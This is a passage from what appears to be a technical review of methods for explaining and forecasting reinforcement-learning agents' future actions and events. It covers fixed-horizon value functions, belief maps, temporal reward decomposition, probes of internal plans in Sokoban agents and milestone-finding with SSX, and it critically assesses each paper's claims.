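De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, developed this kind of learning and noted that subtraction gives the expected reward at a particular future step. They were mainly interested in stability. An ordinary value function learns from its own estimates, so an error can feed back into itself and grow without limit. This can happen when temporal difference learning uses both an approximator, such as a neural network, and data from a different policy. A fixed-horizon value function learns only from the estimate for a shorter horizon, and the chain of horizons ends at F₀, which is exactly zero, so no estimate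 feeds back into itself.

Stable training on data from a different policy matters for explanation because records of the trained agent show only the actions it prefers. Predicting what would follow another action requires exploratory data, in which the agent sometimes acts differently. The records supply the first action and its result, and the trained policy supplies the next action. The method therefore needs the policy and a good set of records, but no simulator. After training, it can make predictions for a new state without further rollouts.

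Longer horizons take more computation, because every recorded move updates H estimates. De Asis and colleagues argue that computers can make these updates in parallel, and offer a shortcut that learns only every n-th horizon. For H = 100 and n = 10, it needs 19 operations per move instead of 100. Subtracting each estimate from the next then gives totals for blocks of ten steps, which might be enough for an operator deciding whether to send a van. But the shortcut sums ten consecutive recorded outcomes, and in exploratory data some of these may result from actions the policy would never take.

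Subtraction is sensitive to errors because the probability of an event at one step is often small, while the two totals being subtracted are much larger and each has an error. If both totals are within 0.05 of the truth, the difference can still be wrong by 0.1, which is larger than any entry in the right-hand column above. The result can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Discounting makes the error worse, because the formula then divides the difference by γʰ⁻¹. At step 30, this multiplies the error by 1.3 for γ = 0.99 and by 21 for γ = 0.9. Ruggeri and colleagues avoided this multiplication by using γ = 1 for their predictors, although they had trained the policy with γ = 0.99.

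### A taxi with nine units of fuel

In their example, a taxi with limited fuel has to fetch a passenger. The predictions show that the policy goes straight to the passenger with 10 units of fuel, but refuels first with 9. Comparing the values of the two states would not reveal this change of plan, only that one state is worth more than the other.

The two states differ only in fuel, so the fuel must be what changes the plan. This is only part of the reason, because the comparison does not show whether 9 units would have been too few. An experienced driver might know that 9 units are plenty and conclude that the policy is overcautious, but testing that would require sending the taxi straight to the passenger with 9 units.

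Predictions like these are easy to read if the environment is predictable, because each event has a probability of 1 at one step and 0 at all the others. Random delays spread the probability over many steps. Suppose a taxi needs ten successful moves to reach its passenger, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. The taxi is certain to arrive eventually, but the chance that it arrives at any particular step is at most 24%. A reader looking for a step with a high probability might wrongly conclude that the taxi will probably fail to arrive.

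For an event that can occur only once, such as the taxi's arrival, the probability that it has happened by step 20 is the sum of its probabilities at each step up to 20. For an event that can recur, the same sum gives the average number of occurrences, which is easy to mistake for a probability. For example, the delivery robot makes 2.4 charging stops on average over fifty steps, but one robot in five makes none. To find the chance of at least one stop, the predictor must stop counting after the first, which the stopping rule in *Horde* makes possible.

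### How far to trust one prediction

Ruggeri and colleagues measured the accuracy of predictors with a 30-step horizon. The mean squared errors (the average squared difference between predicted and correct values) were around 0.0001 to 0.0006 or lower. The largest single errors were much bigger, ranging from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chooses and from about 0.2 to 0.78 for other actions.

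A mean squared error of 0.0006 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.4 percentage points if the outcome is a probability. At most 6% of the predictions can be off by ten points or more. A full explanation covering three events over thirty steps contains ninety predictions, so at that limit it would contain about five such errors on average. These errors may also cluster in a few states, because predictions at longer horizons are learned from those at shorter ones, and errors carry over. In that case, most explanations would be sound, but a few would be wrong throughout.

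The average error also looks better than it should when events are rare at each step. For example, the delivery robot's chance of becoming stranded at exactly step h starts at 2% and falls slowly over the 50 steps. A predictor that always gives zero would have a mean squared error of only 0.00016, well within the range that Ruggeri and colleagues report, yet it would miss the robot's 61% chance of being stranded. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a predictor gets the important events right, though this does not mean that their predictors were useless. A better test would compare a predictor's error with that of the predictor that always gives zero, and would check the cumulative probabilities as well as the single steps.

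For an operator relying on one prediction, the largest errors matter more. When the displayed probability is 20% for an action the policy chooses, the actual probability could in the worst case be 48%. For an action the policy does not choose, a displayed 10% could be 88%. Predictions for these other actions are probably worse because the data contain fewer examples of them and because an unusual action can take the agent into states it seldom visits. People also need these predictions to find out why the agent did not act differently.

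Errors elsewhere can be larger than the largest found in a test, and the display does not show which predictions are poor. If there is a simulator, the operator can check an important prediction by running a hundred rollouts from the same state and first action. The event's frequency across those rollouts has a standard error of at most five percentage points, so an error of 28 points in the prediction would stand out. An operator who has only records can collect the occasions when the predictor gave about 20% and count how often the event followed. That would reveal a general bias, but it could miss an error at one street corner if errors elsewhere cancel it out.

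### What lies beyond the last step

Every list of predictions ends at some step H. If the quantity is never larger than 1 in size, the part of the general value function that lies beyond H is at most

γᴴ / (1 − γ)

The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the list can leave out up to a fraction γᴴ of the maximum. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, this is 37%. Bringing it below 1% takes 44 steps for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999.

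The limit was even looser in the experiments of Ruggeri and colleagues, who trained their policy with γ = 0.99 and stopped the predictions at step 30. In the worst case, where the agent collects the largest possible reward at every later step, this could leave out up to 74% of the maximum value. The predictions leave out nothing if a taxi's trip ends within 30 steps.

Predictions that stop after fifty steps are enough for an operator who asks what the robot will do in the next fifty steps. They may leave out much of what a developer needs to explain why the agent prefers one action, because its learned values also include rewards after that point. The developer can measure this gap for the state in question by subtracting the fixed-horizon total, F_H(s, a), from an accurate ordinary value, Q(s, a). If both use the same rewards and discount factor, the difference is the total discounted reward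 from all later steps. When it is close to zero, the predictions cover the rewards that matter for explaining the agent's choice.

The bound doesn't help choose H for events that carry no reward, so H has to be chosen to fit the stakeholder's question. For example, the robot's chance of being stranded rises from 61% at step 50 to 85% at step 100, and a city auditor would care about that 24-point increase regardless of the discount factor.

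### Which events occur in the same run

Even perfect predictions for every step leave out which events happen together. Suppose two robots each turn left or right at a junction with equal probability, but differ in what they meet on each branch.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left (half of all runs) | Delivers at step 10, blocks the pavement at step 20 | Delivers at step 10, leaves the pavement clear |
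| Turns right (the other half) | Does not deliver, leaves the pavement clear | Does not deliver, blocks the pavement at step 20 |

Both robots have a 50% chance of delivering at step 10 and a 50% chance of blocking the pavement at step 20, so their predictions for these events are identical. But robot A blocks the pavement whenever it delivers, while robot B blocks it only when it doesn't deliver. The city might accept an occasional obstruction that comes with a delivery, but it would have no reason to accept robot B's.

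If two events each have a probability of 50%, the chance that both occur in the same run can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. If each has a probability of 90%, the range narrows to between 80% and 90%. Step-by-step predictions are therefore safest to combine when they are close to 0 or 100%, as in a predictable environment. They are least informative about combinations of events in uncertain environments, where people most need a forecast.

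Someone who knows in advance which combination of events matters can define it as a separate event, such as "blocks the pavement after making a delivery". The state must then record whether the robot has already delivered, and the predictor has to learn the new event from data. This works for a few combinations, but ten events already form 45 pairs, and a person is unlikely to anticipate every pair that will matter.

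Related summaries have the same limitation. The successor representation stores the expected discounted number of visits to each state, and the review *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that it cannot be used to simulate trajectories. The occupancy measure is similar, giving the discounted time that a policy spends in each state or on each action. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) notes that two policies with the same occupancy measure can produce different distributions of trajectories.

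In *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) recover much of the lost information by learning a collection of possible futures instead of their average. In their example, a policy in a T-shaped maze goes backwards with probability 1/6, right with probability 1/2 and left with probability 1/3. The average merges these three behaviours into one map of where the agent spends its time, as though it spent part of each run in every branch. Their method keeps a separate map for each behaviour, along with its probability.

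Each of these maps combines all the steps of a run, so it can show that a delivery and an obstruction belong to the same future, but not when either occurs. Temporal Policy Decomposition shows when events occur, but not which ones occur together. Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the collection with a fixed number of equally weighted maps. The maze needs six to represent its probabilities exactly: one for going backwards, three for right and two for left. With twenty maps, each represents 5% of the futures, so a 1% chance of disaster has no map of its own. Rollouts preserve both the timing of events and which ones occur together, which is a good reason to store the complete runs even when the display shows only probabilities.

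### Continuous problems and margins of error

The taxi's fuel comes in whole units, but a real robot's position and battery charge vary continuously. Ruggeri and colleagues leave continuous problems, full distributions and confidence intervals to future work. Researchers have made progress on all three, mostly for purposes other than explanation, and some of their results could be used in a better method.

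For continuous problems, the closest work uses geometric horizon models, which generate examples of future states directly instead of simulating every step. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model from recorded moves. The model learns to reproduce the next recorded state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a later state that its own previous version generates from that next state. Repeating this produces a model whose samples come from random times in the future, with step k having probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹. Earlier models predicted poorly beyond 20 to 50 steps. The new one uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into realistic samples, and it predicts accurately at horizons more than five times as long.

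An operator could draw a thousand future states from such a model and count how many show a stranded robot. Unlike with Temporal Policy Decomposition, nobody has to choose the events before training, as long as a single state shows whether an event has occurred. However, the operator can't tell from the count when the robot would become stranded. With γ = 0.99, the sampled states are 100 steps ahead on average, but 39% come from the first fifty steps and 13% from beyond step 200. For the three-state delivery robot, about 65% of the samples would show it stranded. The figure would be almost the same for a robot that always broke down at step 43, and for one with a 65% chance of breaking down on its first move and no risk afterwards, yet the operator would need to respond to these robots very differently.

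*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) describes a simpler way to train these models, which is to take later states from recorded trajectories. This would approximate the right distribution if the trajectories were infinitely long and came directly from the policy in question. The paper acknowledges that real trajectories come from several data-collecting policies and end early, so they leave out any states that would have come afterward.

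For a single yes-or-no event, the probability already gives the full distribution. For other quantities, the average can mislead. If half the robots have a full battery at step fifty and the other half have an empty one, the expected charge is 50%, although no robot has that charge. The operator would need the distribution to see that half the robots have no charge left.

Work on margins of error has advanced furthest for total reward. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) constructs an interval that should contain the total discounted reward from a given state in, say, 90% of cases. Conformal prediction measures prediction errors on held-out data and adds a margin large enough to cover the chosen share of them. No record is long enough to show the total reward of an endless run, so the method adds up the rewards of k recorded steps and fills in the rest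 with a random draw from a learned distribution of later rewards. It also reweights the data so that the recorded states, and where necessary the recorded actions, resemble those the prediction is for.

The first two tests used a two-state chain and a problem with a continuous two-dimensional state, with k from 1 to 5 and fifty repetitions. The intervals contained the total close to 90% of the time, including when the data came from a different policy. Intervals taken directly from the learned distribution contained it too rarely. The method's intervals also contained the total close to 90% of the time on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The first two tests provide little evidence about very long horizons because they used γ = 0.8, for which rewards after step 21 make up less than 1% of the maximum total.

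The 90% coverage is also an average over states. In the simple version that Gan and colleagues present, the margin is the same for every state, so the interval tends to be too wide where the future is predictable and too narrow where it isn't. Coverage may be below 90% for a robot with a nearly flat battery at the foot of a hill.

For single events, the operator needs a confidence interval for the predicted probability, which would show how far it could be from the true one. Applying the same method would not be enough here either. If the robot has a 30% chance of charging at step twelve, a set of outcomes that is right 90% of the time has to include both charging and not charging, so the operator learns nothing from it.

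## Whether the agent's own expectations can be recovered

Rollouts and trained predictors estimate what an agent will do, which may differ from what its training led it to expect. Suppose a delivery robot was trained in a simulator where the charger by the market was always free, but now works in a town where other robots usually occupy it. Rollouts in the town would show the robot driving to that charger, waiting and running out of battery. They wouldn't show that its Q-value for going there is still based on being able to charge immediately. A developer who knew this would correct the simulator, while one who saw only the rollouts might think the robot sets off too late.

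An expectation here is an estimate of the future that the agent learned in training. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) give several reasons why such estimates can differ from a simulation, including chance, differences between the training environment and the real one, biases in the learning method, and training on reused records. One of their agents, which learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of records, stops drawing cards too early. A rollout shows it stopping, and the expectations recorded during its training also show that it stops because it overestimates its risk of going over 21.

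### What a single value leaves out

Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can extract expectations like these from an ordinary value-learning agent after training. Such an agent stores a Q-value for each action and picks the action with the highest. Their theorem is that post-hoc interpretation is impossible in any MDP with more than one optimal policy, because the same value fits several futures.

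The proof is an example in which an agent starts at a fork and goes up or down. On either branch, it then chooses between a move worth 2 and a move worth 1. The best total is 2 on both branches, so the value of the starting state is 2, and the branch the agent will take can't be determined from this value.

The ambiguity can arise without a tie between policies. For example, if a robot can enter only one street, a Q-value of 5 for entering it could mean that the customer there always accepts a delivery worth 5, or that the customer is home half the time to accept a delivery worth 10.

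In another respect, the proof establishes less than the paper claims. Someone who examines a trained agent usually has all its Q-values, not just one. The full table shows that the agent would take the move worth 2 on either branch, and the tie-breaking rule, which is part of the agent's program, determines which branch it enters at the fork. The example therefore shows that a single value doesn't identify the future, but not that the values, the policy and the environment together fail to identify it. The paper goes too far in concluding that no post-hoc method could produce such explanations.

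A stronger argument compares two robots that trained in different towns. In one town the customer always took the delivery, which was worth 5. In the other, the delivery was worth 10 but succeeded half the time. If each delivery ends the run and both robots' estimates have settled, their tables are identical, so examining the robots alone cannot show which town each trained in. A developer who has kept the training simulators can still run each policy in its own town and count the deliveries, but this recovers what an agent expected only if its estimates were accurate. The blackjack agent's mistake came from its particular records, so simulating the true game would not reproduce it.

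The argument also applies only when an agent's values are all there is to examine. Yau and colleagues say they do not try to understand an agent's internal computations. A neural network computes many intermediate numbers to produce a Q-value, and their theorem doesn't rule out finding expectations among those numbers.

### Recording expectations during training

Their remedy is to collect the missing information while the agent learns. Next to each Q-value, the learner keeps a belief map, H(s, a), which holds the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit every pair of state and action after taking action a in state s. Each time a recorded move changes the Q-value, the same move changes the map:

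H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. The rule for Q is the same, except that the reward replaces 1(s, a).

For the customer who is at home half the time, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the map for entering the street contains 0.5 successful deliveries, each worth 10, and the Q-value is 5. If the next record shows a successful delivery, the map's entry rises to 0.55 and the Q-value to 5.5, which is still ten times the entry. After a run of lucky records, both numbers would be too high in the same proportion, and the developer could see from the map which event the robot overestimates.

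Yau and colleagues prove that, throughout training, multiplying each entry of the map by the reward for its state and action and adding up the results gives the Q-value. This sum and the Q-value agree at the start because both are zero, and every update changes them in the same way. The proof requires this zero start and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. In blackjack the reward also depends on the dealer's hidden cards, so Yau and colleagues added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

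Belief maps closely resemble the successor representation. The two towns have different belief maps because one map contains a whole delivery worth 5 and the other contains half a delivery worth 10. But like the successor representation, belief maps don't show whether the robot expects to charge before or after delivering.

A test on Cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, shows the difference between an agent's expectations and its behaviour. The game has no randomness, so simulations from the same start always give the same result, but the belief map spreads over many futures. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the agent's coarse view of the game, which they had divided into 162 states. The agent cannot distinguish between slightly different positions that lead to different outcomes, so it is uncertain about a future that a simulator can predict exactly.

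In Taxi, where an agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination, the early maps overlay several possible routes as well as the outward and return journeys. Later maps narrow to a single shortest path as the trip proceeds. Taxi is small, with 500 states and six actions, but a complete set of maps for its 3,000 state-action pairs would contain nine million numbers.

For larger problems, a second neural network can learn the maps. The guarantee then no longer holds, because neural networks start from random numbers instead of zero. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute to the agent an intention it never had, and in extreme cases to hold the wrong party accountable for an accident. They consider the method best suited to problems small enough for a table.

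### Dividing the value by time

Towers and colleagues' Temporal Reward Decomposition keeps less information but works on larger problems. For each action, the network outputs N + 1 numbers instead of a single Q-value: the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps, and the expected total discounted reward after that. These numbers add up to the action's Q-value, and the agent chooses the action with the largest sum.

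In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Each Q-value is the sum of a list of expected discounted rewards, one per step. The lists are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down. These lists show that the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

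Much as in Temporal Policy Decomposition, the network learns its predictions from those for the following state, shifted one step later. The last two predictions are merged to keep the list the same length. But the agent here chooses its actions using these predictions, whereas Temporal Policy Decomposition adds predictors without changing the agent. For longer horizons, each output can cover a block of steps, so six outputs could cover thirty steps in blocks of five.

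The method splits the value by time step but doesn't separate the possible outcomes at each step. If the robot's delivery would happen on the next step, a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing both appear as 5 at step one. The exception is a game where every reward is either 0 or 1, because the expected reward is then the probability of receiving a 1. Towers interprets the Atari predictions as probabilities because training limits each reward to at most 1. However, the outputs aren't constrained to be valid probabilities, and one prediction for the brick-breaking game Breakout is 1.03.

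### Retraining an existing agent

Training an Atari agent from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Towers and colleagues started from published agents. These were deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that take the screen as input and output a Q-value for each action. A procedure called QDagger transfers such an agent's skill to a new network with the longer output. The new network (the student) first trains for a million steps on records from the original agent (the teacher). An extra penalty, weighted by how their scores compare, discourages the student from choosing differently from the teacher. The student then trains on up to four million steps of its own play. One run took about seven hours on a single graphics processor.

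The experiments covered three games and lists of 5 to 25 rewards, as well as blocks of different sizes, with three repeats of each setting. The students came close to their teachers' scores throughout, and longer lists did not make them worse. These are the scores reported for one setting, with N = 25:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
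| Ms Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The explanations use N = 40. In one Space Invaders position, the agent expects a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two predicted rewards form sharp peaks at steps 6 and 15, while the later ones spread over several steps because their timing is less certain. A saliency map can also be applied to one predicted reward at a time. In Breakout, this shows that the prediction for the next step depends mainly on the ball, while the prediction for step 40 depends more on the remaining bricks.

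In Breakout, an agent breaks only two or three bricks in forty steps. The agents trained with γ = 0.99, so if rewards arrived at a constant rate, 67% of the value would lie in the final number, which isn't broken down further. Towers acknowledges that in games where rewards are rare, nearly every number in the list could be zero. The same problem would arise for a delivery robot that gets one reward at the end of its round.

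### Whether the result still describes the original agent

Towers proposes using a retrained agent either to replace the original or to explain it while the original continues to act. Replacement is safer because the predictions then belong to the agent that is acting, and their sum determines its choices. But this is no longer post-hoc explanation, and the replacement would need to go through any tests or approvals that the original passed.

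Using the student to explain the teacher requires evidence that the two are alike. Similar scores are weak evidence, because two robots can deliver the same number of parcels by different routes. The students in the table scored between 3% and 13% higher than their teachers. The difference may be chance, or the extra training may have changed how they play. Towers and colleagues also compared Q-values and found that they became close, especially when each output covered a single step. This is better evidence, although small differences matter when two actions have nearly equal values.

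Even if the student and teacher had identical Q-values, the student's list might not match the teacher's expectations, because different lists can have the same sum. If the two always acted alike in the same game, an accurate list would correctly forecast the teacher's rewards but could still misrepresent what the teacher expected. For example, if the teacher overestimates a distant reward, fresh training might correct that error in the student, and the explanation would then omit the mistake a developer was looking for.

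The thesis claims that agents "implicitly compute their beliefs about the future" when they predict their total reward. It bases this on linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The rule guarantees that a correct Q-value can be divided into expected rewards for each step, but it doesn't show that the agent ever divides it. An agent can learn the right total by adding each reward to its estimate for the next state, without storing the expected reward for each step.

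Towers also writes that the division cannot be reverse-engineered and that a network must learn it separately, which agrees with Yau's argument and undercuts the claim. A training result supports this, since the longer output did not converge to the correct list when Towers and colleagues trained it only to get the sum right. An agent can therefore have an accurate total without an accurate breakdown in its outputs. Its inner layers might still contain one, but only examining them could establish that.

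### Reading plans inside the network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports such an examination of an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid and can't pull them, so one bad push may make the level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in component for simulating the game. Its network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square, and it updates these numbers three times before each move.

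They trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, on these numbers. For each square, one probe predicts whether the agent will step there again before the episode ends and, if so, from which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off the square, and which way. Each probe has only 160 adjustable weights, which is too few for it to work out a solution itself. The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and did far better on new levels than similar probes given only the board. When their outputs are drawn as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though one is sometimes missing.

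These predictions extend to the end of the level, much further than a list of 40 rewards would in a long game. An arrow shows which way a box will leave a square but not when, so a reader has to work out the order of events from how the arrows connect.

A probe might pick up numbers that accompany a plan but don't affect behaviour. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed the numbers inside the network so that the probes' patterns indicated "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the change as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

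Altering the patterns to change the agent's own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 30%, with large variation between repeats. Altering the patterns to change a box's path succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The patterns therefore affect what the agent does, unlike an outside predictor's estimates.

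The plan also develops while the agent computes. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start, the probes' predictions improved with each extra round of computation. In some levels, the arrows first showed an impossible route and then changed to a longer one that worked. An explanation that displays the plan too early may show a route the agent is about to abandon.

These results are consistent with Yau's theorem, because the probes read much more than the agent's value estimates. They show that some agents contain expectations that others can read after training, without altering the agent. It is an open question how many agents do. Sokoban has no randomness, the player sees the whole board, and this network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square. The researchers also had to guess in advance which concepts to look for. A robot in traffic would need to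 plan for several possible futures, and its network might not arrange them in a map-like layout.

### How well internal plans predict

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how much access to an agent's internal workings improves forecasts of its actions. They also used Sokoban, and trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions. They counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

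The largest gains came from agents that plan explicitly. One of these, MuZero, simulates many courses of action in a learned model of the game before each move. The predictor was right 40% of the time when given only the current board and action. Accuracy rose to 87% when it also received the course of action that MuZero had simulated most often. Both results used 50,000 recorded moves for training. MuZero searches again after every move, so it may depart from that plan. If errors kept occurring at the same rate, the chance of predicting fifty actions in a row would be about 25%.

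Access to the internal numbers improved predictions only moderately, both for an agent of the type that Bush and colleagues studied and for IMPALA, an agent that shows no sign of planning. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of the probes, because the comparisons were different. The probes were compared with a linear probe that sees only the board, which is a weak competitor, while Chung and colleagues gave the board to a much more powerful network that could work out part of the solution itself. Their agents had also trained on a tenth as many moves. The results suggest that the internal numbers make a plan easier to read, without necessarily adding much that a strong predictor couldn't learn from the board.

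Chung and colleagues also tried simulating each agent in a learned model of the game. When they deliberately made the model less accurate, action forecasts based on the agents' internal plans held up better than those based on simulation. The results for event forecasts were mixed.

In these tests, the event to predict was whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. MuZero's plans helped predict this, but the internal numbers of the agents without an explicit planner did not. Chung and colleagues suggest that those agents may ignore the blue square because it has no effect on their reward. Likewise, if a delivery robot's reward is unaffected by blocked pavements, its network may contain no expectation about them to recover.

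## Reducing a long future to a few milestones

A fifty-step rollout of the delivery robot contains fifty actions and fifty-one states. Each state lists the robot's position, its battery charge, the parcels on board and the traffic nearby. Predicting three events at every step produces 150 probabilities. An operator who reads all of this may still not know where the robot is going, because most entries are routine and the few that matter aren't marked. A dispatcher would say that the robot will cross the river bridge, unload at the market and return to the depot. These three milestones cover several hundred steps, and a listener who knows the town can fill in the streets between them.

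Milestones also let the operator check the forecast, since a robot that turns away from the bridge has already departed from it. The difficulty is finding milestones from the policy's behaviour rather than from someone's idea of a sensible journey. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) does this with a method called Strategic State eXplanation (SSX).

### Finding the likeliest paths

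SSX works with the states that the agent can reach within N moves of the starting state, because a list of all states is usually too long. In a small version of Pac-Man, the number of these states about doubled or tripled with each additional move. At that rate, eight moves lead to between 256 and 6,561 states, and twenty lead to between one million and 3.5 billion. Luss and colleagues used limits of six or eight moves in their larger games. To cover a longer future, a user has to run SSX again from later states.

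The next step is to join the states into a graph. If the agent moves from s to s′ in one step with probability L(s, s′), the edge from s to s′ has weight −log L(s, s′). Logarithms turn the product of the moves' probabilities into a sum, so the path with the smallest total weight is the most probable.

Suppose the robot goes directly from its street corner to the bridge with probability 0.3, and otherwise takes a side street, from which it reaches the bridge on the next move with probability 0.9. The direct route has a weight of 1.20. The side-street route takes two moves but has a weight of 0.36 + 0.11 = 0.47, so it counts as the shorter path. Its probability is 0.63. No weight is negative, so a standard route-finding algorithm can find the most likely path between every pair of states.

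### Grouping states and choosing among them

SSX then sorts the states into groups. For a group Φ and a state s, let C(s, Φ) be the number of most likely paths that start at another state in Φ, end outside Φ and pass through s. For example, if a room has 25 squares, including its only door, and the policy leads from every square through the door to the same ten squares beyond, the door lies on 24 × 10 = 240 of these paths. A square that the agent crosses when it starts from six of the others lies on 6 × 10 = 60, and a corner that it never crosses from another square lies on none.

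The groups should minimise

Σ_Φ Σ_{s in Φ} [ |x(s) − c_Φ|² − η C(s, Φ) ]

Here x(s) gives the coordinates of state s, and c_Φ is the centre of its group. The coordinates come from spectral clustering, a standard technique that gives similar coordinates to states that are well connected in the graph. The first term keeps each group compact. The second, weighted by a user-chosen η, favours including states that lie on many of the group's exits, such as doorways. The algorithm starts with random groups. It then moves each state to the group with the smallest bracketed value and recalculates the centres, repeating these two steps until the total barely changes.

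Luss and colleagues state that the procedure converges because the total falls in every round. This holds for ordinary clustering, where moving a point to the nearest centre can only reduce the total. In SSX, moving one state also changes the path counts of others, and the proof does not account for this.

Within each group, the milestones g₁, g₂, … should maximise

Σᵢ C(gᵢ, Φ) − λ Σ_{i<j} max[ p(gᵢ, gⱼ), p(gⱼ, gᵢ) ]

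where p(g, g′) is the probability of the likeliest path from g to g′. The first sum favours states that many outgoing paths cross. The second penalises pairs in which one state probably leads to the other, so that the method doesn't choose two neighbouring squares of the same doorway. The paper's notation leaves open whether p is a path's probability or its length, but only a probability works, because a penalty on length would favour states that are close together. In the group that contains the agent's final goal, the goal itself is the only milestone.

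SSX picks the milestones greedily, starting with the best single state and then repeatedly adding the state that raises the objective most. In the experiments, Luss and colleagues kept adding states as long as each raised the objective by at least 10%. They justify the greedy method by showing that the objective is submodular, meaning that a new state adds less when the set already contains more.

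Their appendix proves this property but does not bound how far the result may fall short of the best choice. The well-known guarantee that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible score also requires that adding a state never lowers the score. Here, adding a state can lower the score because the penalty may exceed the new state's count. Suppose a junction lies on ten outgoing paths and two bridges lie on nine each. Selecting either bridge with the junction carries a penalty of 10, and selecting the two bridges together carries none. Greedy selection takes the junction and stops with a score of 10, although the two bridges would score 18.

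### Doors, keys and ghosts

In Four Rooms, a standard exercise, an agent crosses an 11 × 11 grid, divided by walls into four rooms, to reach a goal in the upper right corner. The grid is small enough for SSX to use every state. Luss and colleagues asked SSX for four groups of states, and these matched the four rooms almost exactly, with the doors as milestones. In the two rooms next to the goal's room, the first milestone was the door into that room. SSX used only the moves that the policy makes, without a map of the walls.

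For comparison, the researchers grouped the same squares by the action the policy takes there. This gave scattered patches, some of which split a single room, so they are hard to use for describing a journey. But in this game and the others, the researchers chose the number of groups by what people would find easiest to understand, rather than calculating it.

The other three games have far more states, and neural networks choose the actions. In Door-Key, an agent has to go through a door into the next room. In one version, it must fetch a key first. Minipacman has one ghost, which the player can catch after eating a pill. The researchers trained one policy to eat all the food and another to hunt the ghost.

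| Game and policy | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Door-Key, locked door | Facing the key, picking it up, opening the door |
| Door-Key, unlocked door | Facing the door, going through it, reaching the goal |
| Minipacman, eating food | Clearing the food beside the pill; avoiding the ghost and ignoring the pill |
| Minipacman, hunting the ghost | Approaching the ghost after eating the pill; retreating from the pill while the ghost is near it |
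| Pong | Paddle near the bottom while the ball heads for the upper wall; paddle above a ball that is closer |

The Door-Key and pong rows combine several runs of SSX, while the two milestones in each minipacman row come from a single run. The Door-Key runs started from different points along one path. The minipacman results are the best evidence that the milestones depend on the policy, because both policies play on the same board and only their training differs. People in a small study could usually use the milestones to tell the two policies apart. In Door-Key, the task changes along with the policy, so either may explain the different milestones.

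In Pong, SSX has no access to the opponent's policy, so it has to estimate the transition probabilities by simulation. Luss and colleagues explain the low paddle as the agent waiting to see where the opponent moves, but this is their own interpretation, since the method outputs only a picture of the board. One Door-Key milestone shows the agent facing the door but no closer to it, which they justify by saying that a milestone explains the policy, not human intuition. That may be right, but one could defend any odd milestone this way, including one caused by a fault in the method.

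They tested how stable the milestones are in minipacman. When they changed the limit N between 3 and 6 moves, the player's position in the main milestone shifted by 0.70 to 1.29 squares on average. Removing three pieces of food from the starting board shifted it by 0.63 squares. A player can get at most three squares away in three moves, so a shift of about one square is a substantial part of the available range, even though it looks small on a 10 × 7 board. The paper doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen reachable states, so it doesn't show how much stability the method provides.

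Another weakness is that the count C weights every destination equally, however unlikely the agent is to go there. Suppose the robot reaches a junction where it turns left 95% of the time into a lane with three corners, and otherwise turns right and crosses a bridge to a district with forty corners. If ten corners lead to the junction, the lane's entrance lies on about 30 outgoing paths and the bridge on about 400. The bridge becomes the main milestone, although the robot crosses it on only one trip in twenty. Luss and colleagues mention a variant that adds up the paths' probabilities instead of counting the paths. If the robot passes every corner on the side it chooses, the lane then scores about 28 and the bridge about 20. With either version, an operator should see how often the robot reaches each milestone, and a hundred rollouts are enough for a rough estimate.

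### Drawing the policy as a graph

SSX starts from a single state and gives no probabilities for moving between its groups. Policy graphs give these probabilities for the whole policy. Each node stands for a group of states, and each arrow is labelled with the probability that the agent's next step leads to the node at its end. An operator can find the node for the robot's current state and follow the arrows as far ahead as needed.

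Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build such graphs from recorded moves, for policies that always take the same action in the same state. They first group the states by the action the policy takes, then repeatedly split a group on whichever yes-or-no feature makes the largest difference to the value function, until no feature makes much difference. Each arrow's probability is the share of recorded moves starting in one node that lead to the other.

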